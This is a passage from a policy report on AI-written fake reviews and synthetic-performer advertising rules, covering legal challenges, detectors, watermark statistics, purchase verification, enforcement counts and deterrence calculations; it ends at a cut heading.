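The most common objection is that people who invent customers won't admit to it. Robert Freund, an advertising lawyer quoted by Net Influencer, expects cheaper AI tools to lead to more breaches of the FTC's existing disclosure rules. New York's $1,000 penalty is unlikely to deter someone already willing to risk the FTC's $53,088 penalty for a fake testimonial.

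Labels could help dishonest sellers who leave them off. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues found in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020) that when some false headlines carried warnings, people rated the false headlines without warnings as more accurate. Shoppers used to seeing "AI-generated performer" labels might similarly assume that any unlabelled face is real.

Supporters can reply that a missing label is easier to prove than a fake testimonial. To prove a testimonial is fake, an investigator may have to look for a customer who never existed. Proving that a video needed a label takes the merchant's invoice from an avatar service and some evidence that the merchant knew what it had bought. Marking at the source also doesn't depend on the merchant's honesty, because the tool adds the mark before the merchant sees the result. But a seller can use a model that runs on its own computer and adds no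 mark, and how well marks survive in ordinary text is a separate problem.

A related objection, made by the Californian coalition, is that people will stop reading labels if they appear on everything. This is reasonable where an AI-generated hand holds the kettle and nobody is misled. Freund doubts that it necessarily matters to anyone "simply based on the fact that somebody appears real when they're not". California's limit to prominent performers partly addresses this problem, but New York's law has no such limit.

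### Labels on false claims

Labelling a fake testimonial does not make it true, and Croke Fairchild warns that an AI-generated customer's endorsement of a product is unlawful under the FTC's rule with or without a label, because "the endorsement itself is the violation".

A small business that reads about New York's law might add "AI-generated performer" to its video and assume that is enough, even though the avatar still claims to have used the advertised kettle every morning for a year. Viewers could think the avatar is speaking for a real customer, so the advertisement would still deceive them despite the accurate label. New York's legislature specified that the section doesn't reduce anyone's rights under other laws, so a merchant can't use the label as a defence.

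### Compelled speech

American advertisers can also argue that the First Amendment protects them from having to publish a statement they didn't choose. Courts give commercial speech less protection than political speech and accept required disclosures more readily than bans. In *Zauderer* (1985) the Supreme Court upheld a rule that made lawyers who advertised "no fee unless you win" disclose that losing clients might still owe costs. A state can generally require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" that prevents deception, if the burden is reasonable.

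The notice in California's bill, "This performance features a synthetic performer", is factual and seems uncontroversial. The legislature declared in the bill that the notice is purely factual and necessary to prevent deceptive advertising. The Senate Judiciary Committee thought the state likely had a substantial interest in the disclosure.

The state laws are open to challenge because they apply even when nobody is deceived about the product. In *International Dairy Foods Association v. Amestoy* (1996), the federal appeals court that covers New York considered a Vermont law that required labels on milk from cows treated with a growth hormone, although Vermont didn't claim that the milk was unsafe. The court held that consumer curiosity alone was not a strong enough reason to compel even an accurate statement. An advertiser could argue that viewers who want to know whether an actor is real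 are also merely curious.

Five years later the same court upheld a Vermont law on labelling products that contain mercury, and limited *Amestoy* to cases where curiosity is the state's only reason. New York has a better reason, since supporters of its law say the notice prevents deception. That argument is strong when an advertisement invents a kettle owner, but weaker when an AI-generated model only stands next to the kettle. A court might therefore uphold the law in general but refuse to apply it to some advertisements. Advertisers could also challenge the word "conspicuously", which the law does not define, because a notice large enough to comply with certainty could take up much of a small online advertisement.

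### Federal moves against state AI laws

Hours after Hochul signed New York's law, President Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI. Davis+Gilbert describes the order as an attempt to halt state rules in favour of a federal standard that did not yet exist. It directed the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws in court, and made some federal funding conditional on states not having "onerous" ones. According to *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'* (Huamani, 2026), supporters of the order feared that differing state rules would slow American companies and help China.

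An executive order can't repeal a state statute. Congress could override state laws by passing its own, and a court could strike one down, but until then merchants have to obey New York's law. It is unclear whether the order was meant to cover a law like New York's, which regulates advertisements and places no requirements on companies that develop AI. The order did not deter Hawaii or California, which both enacted their laws after it.

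The Department of Justice could challenge New York's law using the compelled-speech argument, or by claiming that the law burdens trade between states. The second claim has some merit if New York applies the law to every national campaign that New Yorkers might see, which the text leaves open. A claim that the FTC Act displaces the law looks weaker, because a merchant can easily label an avatar and still obey the FTC.

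## Whether AI-written reviews can be recognised

A regulator that suspects a merchant can ask for its sales records and check whether the reviewers were customers. A platform can't do that for every review it receives, so duties to remove, label or trace AI-written reviews depend on some easier way of recognising them. The platform could have people or a chatbot read the text, run software trained to spot AI writing, or look for a mark left by the writing tool. It could also ignore the text and check whether the reviewer bought the product.

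### People and chatbots as judges

Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, tested whether people and chatbots could tell real product reviews from invented ones. They used 1,000 genuine Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products, which averaged 30 words. More than half contained a misspelling. They then told ChatGPT o1 to write similar reviews, varying the length, using some slang and making about five mistakes in every ten reviews.

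In the first study, 288 adults in the UK read 25 genuine reviews and 25 invented ones in random order, alongside details of each product. They were asked to imagine working in Amazon's quality assurance department and mark each review as real or fake. They were right 50.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 66% of the genuine reviews but only 36% of the fakes. They were also overconfident, and neither confidence nor familiarity with AI was associated with better accuracy.

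The second study gave the same 50 reviews to seven leading AI models, three times each. None of the models scored above 50%, and two scored below 40%. Together they picked out about 9% of the fakes. ChatGPT o1, which had written the fakes, recognised a fake only once in 75 attempts. Grok-3 labelled every review as real.

The third study looked for features that made a review hard to judge, and found that people and models erred in opposite directions. People often took genuine reviews with high ratings for fakes, and they were worst at spotting fakes with low ratings, which would help a rival who wanted to attack our kettle. Meng and colleagues call this distrust of praise a "scepticism bias". The models had a "veracity bias", meaning they accepted almost anything as real, and long fakes fooled them more than short ones. A long, fake four-star review with one small complaint would probably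 fool both people and models.

The result for human readers comes from 14,400 judgements, but all were of the same 50 reviews, which came from one product category and one AI model. The prompt also told the model to imitate the flaws of real reviews, so a less careful broker might produce fakes that are easier to spot.

Chatbots seem to have improved at recognising AI-written text since then. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) reports that the newest models rarely mistake a fully human document for an AI-written one. A 30-word review gives a model much less evidence than a document does, so the improvement may not carry over to reviews.

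### Detectors trained on examples

Specialised detectors recognise AI-written text much better than general chatbots do. Developers train them on large numbers of human-written and AI-written texts. The detector then scores each new text and flags those above a threshold the user chooses. A lower threshold catches more AI-written text but also produces more *false positives*, which are human-written texts flagged as AI-written.

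Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared three commercial detectors and one open-source detector on 1,992 human-written passages and on AI-written versions of them. The passages included 200 Amazon reviews and 100 restaurant reviews, all from before 2020, so that AI could not have written them. Four AI models each wrote a matching set. These are the results for the Amazon reviews, which averaged about 80 words:

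| Detector | Human-written reviews wrongly flagged | AI-written reviews missed (worst of four models) | Human-written reviews under 50 words wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pangram | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| OriginalityAI | 1.7% | 1.6% | Rejected some texts as too short |
| GPTZero | 2.4% | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| RoBERTa (open source) | 30.6% | 51.0% | 29.5% |

These figures probably overstate how well a platform would do on new reviews, because Jabarian and Imas chose a separate threshold for each type of text using the same texts that they then tested. The sample is also only 200 reviews, so half a percent is one review.

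Detecting AI-written reviews depends heavily on the threshold, the score above which a text is flagged. Pangram's scores run from 0 to 1, and the best threshold for Amazon reviews was below 0.01. At the more natural threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human-written passages and missed only 1% to 3% of the AI-written ones, but most of those passages were long. On average, it scored AI-written restaurant reviews only 0.80 to 0.89 higher than genuine ones, which suggests that it would miss between 10% and 20% of them at a threshold of 0.5.

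### New models, unfamiliar reviews and rewriting

A broker can make AI-written reviews harder to detect by using a model that the detector's developers have never seen. Mao, Wei and colleagues (2025) explain why in *A General Method for Detecting Information Generated by Large Language Models*. Some detectors have no training examples and instead use an AI model to measure how predictable each word is, because AI-written text tends to be more predictable. But text that is predictable to one model may not be to another. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, one such detector, DetectGPT, scored 0.92 on text from the model it used for measuring and 0.6 on text from a different model. Trained detectors have a similar weakness because they learn the patterns of the models in their training examples.

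The evidence is mixed on whether detectors can recognise reviews written by AI models they were not trained on. *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, by Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach, describes a detector trained on 70% of a collection of more than 78,000 AI-written reviews of local businesses. Six models had written the reviews from summaries of real Google reviews. When tested on reviews of 20 to 100 words by three other models, the detector scored over 99% on a measure that combines the share of its flags that were correct with the share of AI texts it caught. It scored 41% on film reviews from another research group's collection. Some of those film reviews came from a model family it had trained on, so the unfamiliar subject and prompts seem to have mattered more than the unfamiliar model. The test with new models used the same prompts as the training examples, whereas a review broker would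 write its own.

Agrahari, Kumar and Singh (2025), in *Can You Really Trust That Review?*, found the same unevenness in Binoculars, an off-the-shelf detector. It was right 89% of the time on their own collection of reviews, but only about 50% of the time on three other collections of product, restaurant and hotel reviews. Their own detector was right 96% to 98% of the time on those three, but it needs a few labelled examples from each new model. A platform can get these easily if it knows which model the broker uses. The reviews their detector still misclassified included very short, generic ones and polished rewrites.

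Two studies from October 2026 show how quickly a good detector can fall behind new AI models, although both used scientific writing, not reviews. *SnapJudge* (2026) found that Pangram 4 labelled at most a quarter of passages by GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 as AI-written or mixed. Both models came out while the paper was being prepared. The paper's own detectors also did worse on the new models, but recovered much of the loss after retraining on 1,150 passages by them, about 1.5% of the training data.

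*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) found that Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human-written abstracts. The share of AI-rewritten abstracts it missed depended strongly on which version of a model had rewritten them. If reviews behave similarly, the best commercial detector is unlikely to flag an honest reviewer, but a broker who always uses the newest model can get many fakes past it until its next update.

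A broker can also run its text through a "humanizer", software that rewrites AI-written text to look more human. When Jabarian and Imas tested detectors on text rewritten by a humanizer called StealthGPT, GPTZero missed about half or more of the AI-written passages, and OriginalityAI missed up to 21% of the shorter ones. Pangram still caught nearly all the long passages and most of the short ones.

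Many platforms publish reviews in dozens of languages, which also makes detection harder. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, found that the detector Binoculars caught only 15% of AI-written text in languages other than English. They also limited their study of the web to pages with at least 500 characters of main text, and most Amazon reviews are far shorter.

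### Watermarks

A watermark avoids the problem of unfamiliar models because the tool maker adds the signal deliberately. In a common design, the software uses a secret key and the preceding words to select a random share of its vocabulary as "favoured" before it chooses each word. It is then slightly more likely to choose a favoured word. The favoured words change each time, so readers don't notice the pattern. Anyone with the key can work out which words were favoured at each point and count how many the text contains.

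A person who knows nothing about the key will use favoured words about *g* of the time, just by chance. The test measures how far a text departs from that:

z = (G − gT) ÷ √(T × g × (1 − g))

Here T is the number of words, G is the number of favoured words, and gT is the number of favoured words expected by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation, the usual size of a chance variation. A z of 2.5 therefore means that the count of favoured words is 2.5 standard deviations above the number expected by chance.

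Suppose the software favours half the vocabulary and 70% of the words in its text are favoured. For a 40-word review, G is 28 and chance would give 20:

z = (28 − 20) ÷ √(40 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 8 ÷ 3.16 ≈ 2.5

About 0.57% of genuine reviews would reach that value by luck, which is about 5,700 false positives per million. The formula uses an approximation, and an exact count for a text this short gives about 8,300. For a 200-word review, G is 140 and chance would give 100:

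z = (140 − 100) ÷ √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 40 ÷ 7.07 ≈ 5.7

Fewer than one genuine review in a hundred million would score that high. The same watermark is therefore nearly conclusive evidence of AI writing in a 200-word review, but weak evidence in a 40-word one.

A false positive rate of one in a million requires a z-score of about 4.75, which takes 141 words at this watermark strength. Meng and colleagues note that current watermarks do not work on texts as short as reviews, and only 10% of the reviews in their sample were longer than 60 words. A stronger bias towards the watermark's favoured words would help, but it would make the writing stilted. Short reviews also leave little room for this bias, because there are few ways to say that a kettle boils quickly.

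A platform can detect a watermark more reliably by testing reviews together. Fifty 40-word reviews of our kettle give it 2,000 words to test, and z rises to about 18. Even if half of the reviews are genuine, so that 60% of the words are favoured, z is about 9. The platform still couldn't tell which reviews came from the tool, but it would know that many did. This works only if the broker used one watermarked tool for the batch.

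The platform also needs each tool maker's key, or a checking service from that maker. If it runs ten makers' tests on every 40-word review and flags any review with a z-score above 2.5 on at least one test, false positives rise to about 56,000 per million.

Brokers can avoid watermarks by running a model without watermarking on their own computers. They can also use such a model to reword a watermarked text, which replaces many of the words the watermark favours, or to translate it into another language and back. The EU AI Act requires tool makers to mark AI-generated text only as far as is technically feasible, and what is feasible for a 40-word review may be limited.

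### Provenance records

A tool can attach a *provenance record* to an image or video, which is signed data that states how the tool made the file and what edits followed. Under Content Credentials, the main standard, the camera or AI tool writes a statement such as "made with generative AI", computes a short code called a hash from the file's contents, and signs both with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody changes the picture, the hash no longer matches, and if somebody changes the statement, the signature fails.

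Signed provenance records could help with video testimonials. A merchant that filmed a real customer could show the camera's record, and a platform could label an avatar video whose record names the AI tool that made it. Such a record is much stronger evidence than a watermark in a short text, because a forger would have to obtain a trusted key rather than succeed by chance. But it doesn't show whether the person in the video owns the product, so an actor reading a script into a camera would also get a valid record.

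A provenance record is also easy to lose. A screenshot or screen recording creates a new file without it, and many platforms discard it when they compress an upload. Others read the record first and show viewers a label. From January 2027, California will prohibit large platforms from knowingly removing these records. Until then, a missing record proves nothing, because most genuine videos don't have one either.

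Pasted text carries no record of where it came from. A file such as a PDF can carry one, but when a merchant pastes a chatbot's paragraph into a review form, only the characters are copied. A platform could set up its own writing tool to record that it helped with a review, but it couldn't do the same for text that a reviewer brought from elsewhere.

### How many flags are wrong

An error rate that sounds low can still produce many false accusations, because most reviews are not AI-written. Suppose AI wrote 10% of a million reviews, and a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 90,000 AI-written reviews and 45,000 human-written ones, so a third of its flags would be wrong.

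In general, if AI wrote a share *b* of the reviews, and the detector catches a share *c* of them and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, the share of flags that are wrong is

f(1 − b) ÷ (f(1 − b) + cb).

The table applies this to a million reviews. The lower false-positive rates are close to those Jabarian and Imas measured for Pangram on Amazon reviews.

| AI-written share | AI text caught | Human text wrongly flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
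| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 90% | 5% | 90,000 | 45,000 | 33% |
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 85% |
| 10% | 90% | 1.9% | 90,000 | 17,100 | 16% |
| 10% | 25% | 0.5% | 25,000 | 4,500 | 15% |

The second row shows why a platform should trust its detector less once it has removed most of its AI-written reviews. In the last row, the broker uses a model that is new to the detector. Wrong flags are fairly rare, but 75,000 AI-written reviews stay up.

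Flags become much more informative when a platform counts them by product. Under the assumptions of the first row, a typical product with 144 reviews would have about 19 flags. If our kettle has 40 human-written reviews and 104 AI-written fakes, it would have

0.9 × 104 + 0.05 × 40 ≈ 96.

A single flag proves little, but 96 flags where the platform expects 19 are a good reason to look at the accounts that posted the reviews. Using a detector this way could be one of the "reasonable steps" that British law requires platforms to take. Deleting every flagged review would be harder to defend, because it would remove the reviews of thousands of innocent people.

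### AI-written and fake reviews

Even a correct flag shows only that AI wrote the words, and the hotel guest's honest review would get one. Suppose half of the 100,000 AI-written reviews in the first row are honest, AI-assisted reviews like that one. The 135,000 flags would then include 45,000 honest reviews with AI wording and 45,000 reviews that people wrote themselves. If every human-written review were genuine, two in three flags would fall on people who did nothing wrong.

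AI wording is also becoming too common to be suspicious. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. Many customers now write with software that suggests or corrects whole sentences, and some may not think of it as AI.

Detectors can flag a text as AI-written after very light AI editing. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) reports that after an AI model made only extremely minor edits to human-written texts, ZeroGPT classified 32% of them as AI-written, Pangram 43% and GPTZero 65%. A non-native speaker who asked a chatbot to fix the grammar of a true complaint could therefore have it removed, a risk that a fluent customer with the same complaint would not face. Newer versions of Pangram have a "mixed" label, which may reduce the problem, but the label doesn't show whether the experience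 was real.

It is just as serious a mistake to treat a review as genuine because a person wrote it. Even a perfect AI detector would pass every fake written by a person, and a broker could hire people to rewrite a chatbot's reviews in their own words.

### Checking the purchase instead of the text

Purchase verification checks whether the reviewer bought the product, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a chatbot wrote the review. Meng and colleagues conclude that review systems without trustworthy verification are now open to mechanised fraud. According to *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026), Trustpilot marks a review as verified after confirming either a transaction or an experience. A marketplace can check a purchase against its own orders, so it would accept the hotel guest's honest paragraph and reject reviews from fifty invented customers who never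 placed an order.

Verification works mainly by making each fake more expensive. Rytr's heaviest users could generate a review for less than a tenth of a cent. Suppose our $30 kettle costs $10 to make and ship, and the marketplace takes a commission of 15%, or $4.50. If the merchant has a paid poster buy the kettle and then refunds the full price, it loses the commission and the kettle, or $14.50. The 104 reviews that lift its average from 3.2 stars to 4.5 would then cost

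104 × $14.50 = $1,508,

plus whatever the posters charge. The merchant makes $15.50 on an ordinary sale, so it would earn this back after about a hundred extra sales. A successful product could sell that many in a few days, so verification discourages small-scale cheating more than it stops a determined merchant.

A rival who wants to attack the kettle has to pay more, because each verified one-star review costs it the full $30, and our merchant keeps the profit on each sale. Verification therefore protects better against malicious reviews than against a merchant's own fakes.

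Merchants have found ways to create an order without the cost of supplying the product. In "brushing", a seller places an order in a stranger's name, posts an empty or nearly empty parcel to a real address so that the courier records a delivery, and then writes the review itself. The recipient might report the parcel, but many people would throw it away. A broker can also buy or steal accounts that already have a purchase history.

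Verification also excludes some honest reviewers. Someone who received a kettle as a gift, or bought it in a shop and reviews it on a marketplace, has used it but has no order on their account. A hotel guest whose employer booked the room has the same problem. A platform can accept photographs of receipts instead, but image generators can produce convincing fakes. The doctor-review site in the German case had to ask reviewers for evidence only when a doctor denied treating them, so most patients would not have to provide any.

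Some platforms have no orders to check reviews against. Google doesn't sell the meals or haircuts that people review on its maps, so it would have to rely on the merchant's records or on location data from the reviewer's phone. Location data would show if a poster was on another continent, but it wouldn't expose one who had only walked past the shop. Customers would also have to let the platform track them, which is a lot to ask of someone who only wants to leave a review.

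## Whether enforcement can keep pace with the volume

Merchants who think they won't be punished have little reason to stop buying fake reviews, even if a platform deletes some of them. How often regulators would have to act depends on the number of fakes, which nobody knows. Platforms and researchers can count only the fakes they recognise, so their totals leave out the most convincing ones.

### A study of 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews

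In September 2026 Lerman and colleagues avoided this problem by testing whether reviews change when AI models improve or get cheaper, rather than trying to recognise AI writing. Their data covered 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews of 136,750 companies from 2023 and 2024. On ten dates in those years OpenAI, then the leading supplier of AI models to developers, cut prices, released a new model or did both. Lerman and colleagues compared reviews from the seven days before each date with those from the seven days after, about 2.8 million reviews in total.

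Reviews also change from week to week for ordinary reasons, such as a holiday sale, so the study needed a comparison group. It used verified reviews, which made up about 60% of the total. These are much harder to fake in bulk, so better AI should mainly affect the unverified ones. The estimated effect is

(unverified after − unverified before) − (verified after − verified before),

with adjustments for differences between companies and between weeks.

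Verified reviews hardly changed. Relative to them, the share of unverified reviews with one star rose by 0.34 percentage points, the share with five stars fell by 0.46 points, and the average rating fell by 0.017 stars. The effect was strongest three to five days after the date. New models seem to have caused it, since price cuts alone had no reliable effect. The price cuts' lack of effect is not surprising, because generating the text of a typical 33-word review already cost only about a hundredth of a cent at OpenAI's March 2023 price.

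Lerman and colleagues favor the explanation that firms use AI more to attack rivals than to praise themselves. A fake one-star review could have come from anyone, unlike a fake five-star review, which points to the business that gains from it. Bad reviews may also affect sales more, and a convincing complaint may be harder to write without a good model. Among companies with at least 50 reviews, the effect was largest for those with the fewest and the most. A few bad reviews can hurt a small firm, and a large one has many customers to lose.

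The data can't show who wrote the reviews, and other explanations fit too:

- Trustpilot had already removed the reviews it considered fake. If its filter catches self-praise better than attacks, firms could be praising themselves just as often without it showing.
- Some attackers may want money, not customers. Mothership (2026) reports that a Singapore beauty chain received bad reviews that it couldn't match to any customer. Someone then sent it screenshots of negative reviews and offered to remove them, though without naming a price.
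- Unhappy customers may simply have found it easier to complain with a better chatbot. Their reviews would be AI-assisted and honest.

The study also found no reliable increase in the number of reviews. The larger share of one-star reviews could therefore come partly from five-star reviews disappearing.

Even if the attack explanation is right, the study gives only a lower bound on the use of AI. It detects changes in the week after an announcement, so a broker who used the same model all year would not affect the estimate. It also misses any reviews Trustpilot removed. It therefore can't be used to estimate what share of reviews AI wrote.

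The measured change is small. The sample had about 8,000 unverified reviews a day, and 0.34% of those is about 27 extra one-star reviews. This conversion is rough because the study weights a company's quiet and busy days equally. Lerman and colleagues consider the effect economically meaningful at Trustpilot's scale. It could matter to a plumber with a dozen reviews, but it is far smaller than the number of fakes Trustpilot says it removes.

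### What removal counts can show

Trustpilot removed 7.8 million fake reviews in 2025, or 11% of the 70 million reviews submitted, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026). It had removed 4.5 million in 2024. The company warned that bad actors were using AI to deceive people on a larger scale.

Trustpilot's earlier reports put the removal rate at about 6%, and Lerman and colleagues describe it as stable from year to year. The rise to 11% was probably more gradual than those accounts suggest, because the 4.5 million reviews removed in 2024 would be 6% of submissions only if people had submitted 75 million reviews that year, more than in 2025.

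A rise in removals can mean that more fakes arrived, that the filter improved or that the company set a stricter threshold. Trustpilot attributed a 53% rise in automated removals in 2024 to better systems, according to TechInformed. Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026) reports that software made 91% of the removals in 2025, while more than 200 specialists handled complex cases. A better filter could also explain much of the 2025 rise.

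Trustpilot's removal figures also don't show how many fakes remain. Suppose its filter wrongly removes 1% of genuine reviews. If 11% of submissions are fake, the filter must catch about 92% of them to produce the reported 7.8 million removals, or 11% of all reviews, and about 600,000 fakes stay up. If 20% are fake, it produces the same total by catching only 51% of them, and almost 7 million stay up.

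Outside checks show that some fakes get through. Which?, a British consumer organisation, identified reviewers it suspected were fake and looked at other businesses they had reviewed. One business had a Trustpilot alert for misleading behaviour but still scored 4.9 from 974 reviews. First-time reviewers had left 91% of its five-star ratings. Trustpilot removed the suspected fakes from the businesses involved after Which? contacted it.

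Removal rates on different platforms are not comparable. Rijo (2026), in *Google Maps businesses lose 1.95% of new reviews in 7 days*, describes a count of 2.7 million reviews, 1.95% of which disappeared within a week. An outside count like this presumably covers only reviews that Google published, so it misses any that Google blocked before publication. The 1.95% may also include reviews that customers deleted themselves.

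Which?'s *Tackling Fake and Misleading Reviews* cites British government research estimating that about one in seven reviews still on display in popular categories on e-commerce platforms were fake. The estimate covers only those categories and doesn't separate AI-written fakes from the rest.

### Harm to buyers and honest sellers

The best evidence of harm comes from *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), a study of Amazon by the economists He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio. They found products whose sellers were recruiting fake reviewers in Facebook groups, then tracked the products' ratings and sales. Ratings rose while the sellers were buying reviews, and the manipulation had a large effect on sales. After the sellers stopped, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, which suggests that buyers had received worse products than they expected. The study predates ChatGPT, but a buyer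 misled by a fake review loses the same money whether a person or an AI wrote it.

Simon Fraser University's *Fake doctor reviews trusted more than real ones, SFU study finds* (2026) describes research in which people often found fake reviews of clinicians more trustworthy and helpful than real ones. The fakes had more personal health details, which real patients are reluctant to make public. A broker can use a chatbot to invent as many of these details as it wants. Fake reviews of clinicians can also do more harm than fake reviews of a product such as a kettle.

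Some popular figures are less reliable. The Walrus' *Fake Reviews Have Become the Internet’s Perfect Crime* cites a 2019 analysis in which untrustworthy reviews raised the average rating of headphones from 3.99 to 4.89 stars. Even if every untrustworthy review gave five stars, they would have to make up

(4.89 − 3.99) ÷ (5 − 3.99) ≈ 89%

of all the reviews. That is hard to believe for a whole product category.

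The evidence of harm to honest sellers is mostly testimony. The owner of a Toronto computer business, who wouldn't give his name, told CP24 (2026) that a competitor's fake five-star Google reviews were costing him customers. Nobody has measured his losses. Osborne, in the October 2026 study for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, argues that honest sellers in this position have no recourse and are tempted to buy fake reviews themselves. If she is right, each merchant who goes unpunished makes others more likely to buy fake reviews, and the volume grows without any new technology.

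Osborne's policy paper, from a group that campaigns against corporate concentration, describes how the trade works but doesn't estimate its size. She reports that review brokers have kept up with better detection by adopting more sophisticated ways to evade it, and that many of the people involved are outside Canada. She also argues that warning shoppers does little good, which fits the experiments in which people could hardly tell real reviews from invented ones. She would therefore require review sites to detect and report fakes and punish the businesses behind them, and require social media companies to block searches for review groups and vet their advertisers.

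### Cases since 2024

The table counts public actions that the regulators described so far have taken over reviews, including open investigations. It leaves out warning letters and any actions by American states, China and most EU countries, so the true total is higher.

| Regulator | Actions since January 2024 | Involving AI-written text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US (FTC and Department of Justice) | 8: Rytr, Sitejabber, NextMed, TruHeight, Premium Home Service, Digital Forensics, GovAssist, Shein | 1 (Rytr, later set aside), possibly 2 (TruHeight) |
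| UK (CMA) | 7: Google, Amazon and five open investigations | 0 |
| Singapore (CCCS) | 3: Loft Home Furnishing, Lambency Detailing, Reputifly | 2 |
| Canada (Competition Bureau) | 1: Amazon (open) | 0 |
| Italy (competition authority) | 1: Trustpilot | 0 |
| Japan (Consumer Affairs Agency) | 1: a clinic | 0 |
| Total | 21 | 3, possibly 4 |

The FTC sued the telehealth company NextMed in July 2025 over conduct from 2022, before the rule on fake reviews applied, as DLA Piper (2025) notes. In Singapore, the furniture seller Loft posted glowing reviews in the names of seven customers, with real photographs of the furniture in their homes. Mothership's *Loft Home Furnishing caught putting fake 5-star reviews on website, gets warning* (2024) reports that the customers knew nothing about the reviews. Italy fined Trustpilot €4 million in March 2026 over whether its reviews were authentic and representative,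 and Trustpilot said it would appeal.

CCCS caught both Loft and Lambency Detailing through complaints from customers they had impersonated. A merchant that invents its customers is unlikely to face such complaints, so the small number of AI cases is weak evidence that AI-written fakes are rare.

Enforcement cases are very few compared with the volume of offending reviews. If each offender had bought 104 reviews, as the kettle seller did, the 7.8 million that Trustpilot removed in 2025 would represent 75,000 offenders on one platform. The real number is probably smaller, since some of those reviews came from people posting in bulk. A more cautious figure is 10,338, the number of active consumer warnings Business Quarter reports for 2025. Trustpilot can place these warnings on the profiles of businesses that persistently break its rules.

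Adding the 45 Reputifly clients who gave undertakings brings the regulators' total to 66 in about three years, or 22 a year. Even if every one of those actions had been against a business with a Trustpilot warning, a business's chance of facing one would have been

22 ÷ 10,338 ≈ 0.2% a year.

Enforcement is more likely against a company that takes tens of millions of dollars from consumers than against a small shop selling a mediocre product.

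### When fake reviews pay

Suppose fake reviews bring our merchant an extra $20,000 in profit, or about 1,300 sales at $15.50 each. If the merchant is caught, it loses $750,000, the amount TruHeight and its owners are paying. A merchant that cares only about money is deterred if the expected loss is greater than the gain:

chance of being caught × $750,000 > $20,000,

so the chance has to exceed 20,000 ÷ 750,000, or about 2.7%. This is the chance over the whole time the merchant is at risk, not per year. At 0.2% a year, even five years would add up to only about 1%.

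The reviews cost so little that they can be left out of the sum. CNA found suppliers in Singapore selling fake reviews for S$5 a post, and *Inside Singapore's fake review trade* (Rahman, 2026) reports listings at S$1 to S$2. At those prices, 104 reviews cost between S$104 and S$520.

The answer depends heavily on what the merchant actually stands to lose:

| Loss if caught | Chance of being caught needed to deter a $20,000 gain |
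| --- | --- |
| $750,000 | 2.7% |
| $100,000 in lost sales after a public apology | 20% |
| $50,000, because the merchant owns nothing more | 40% |
| $11,000, roughly India's maximum fine for a first breach | Even certainty isn't enough |
| $5,000 in lost sales after a public apology | Even certainty isn't enough |

An undertaking alone lets the merchant keep its $20,000, so any deterrence has to come from harm to its reputation, which varies a lot between businesses. After the Reputifly case, several companies posted apologies on social media, and AsiaOne's *Businesses apologise after consumer watchdog uncovers fake review operation* (2026) quotes one as saying "We regret our conduct". Rahman reports that buyers of fake reviews in Singapore include doctors and lawyers, whose clients care a great deal about honesty. An apology could cost a law firm much more than $20,000 but might hardly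 affect a shop that sells kettles to one-time customers.

British law is a stronger deterrent in theory. The maximum fine of £300,000 would deter a merchant that stood to gain £20,000 from breaking the law if the chance of being fined were at least 6.7%. Settling early can cut the fine by up to 40%, to £180,000, which raises the required chance to 11%.

Platforms can provide some of the missing deterrence. If there is a 30% chance that the marketplace will suspend the kettle listing, and the suspension would cost the merchant $50,000 in profit, the merchant's expected loss is $15,000. The regulator then has to add only the remaining $5,000 in expected loss, which takes about a 0.7% chance of a $750,000 penalty. This is probably the best argument for combining merchant liability with platform duties, since neither has to provide all the deterrence.

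### Suing brokers and using their records

Platforms also sue the people who sell fake reviews. In 2015 Amazon sued more than 1,000 people who had offered reviews on the freelance site Fiverr, and in 2022 it sued the administrators of more than 10,000 Facebook groups. In 2023 Google sued a man it accused of creating hundreds of fake business profiles and posting thousands of fake reviews on them. In October 2024 Amazon and Google each sued the operators of Bigboostup, a website that sold fake reviews for both platforms.

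These lawsuits don't depend on a regulator making the case a priority, and platforms can afford good lawyers. A platform can also use what it learns about a broker's clients to suspend those clients' listings. But closing a Facebook group does little harm to its administrator if a new group can replace it the same day, and a judgment against a broker abroad may be impossible to collect. Platforms also choose which cases to bring. According to Osborne, Canada's Competition Bureau is examining whether Amazon has a "business interest" in letting fake reviews remain. The Bureau has made no finding against the company.

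Criminal cases are rarer but much more frightening. In 2018 an Italian court sentenced the owner of PromoSalento, a business that sold fake hotel reviews, to nine months in prison, after Tripadvisor shared its evidence with the authorities.

For deterring merchants, the broker's client list matters more than the broker's punishment. Suppose a regulator has a 0.2% chance of finding a merchant directly but a 5% chance of catching its supplier. If the supplier's records name every client, the merchant's total chance of being caught is

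1 − (0.998 × 0.95) ≈ 5.2%,

which is above the 2.7% threshold. The Reputifly case shows that this can happen, because one supplier led CCCS to about 100 businesses. It also makes each client depend on the carefulness of someone whose trade is deception.

Brokers can respond by keeping fewer records and taking payments that are hard to trace. AI may further weaken enforcement that relies on brokers' records, because a merchant whose own software writes and posts the reviews has no broker and appears on no client list. But the merchant still needs accounts that look like they belong to customers, and bulk account sellers keep their own records.

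### Foreign sellers and private claims

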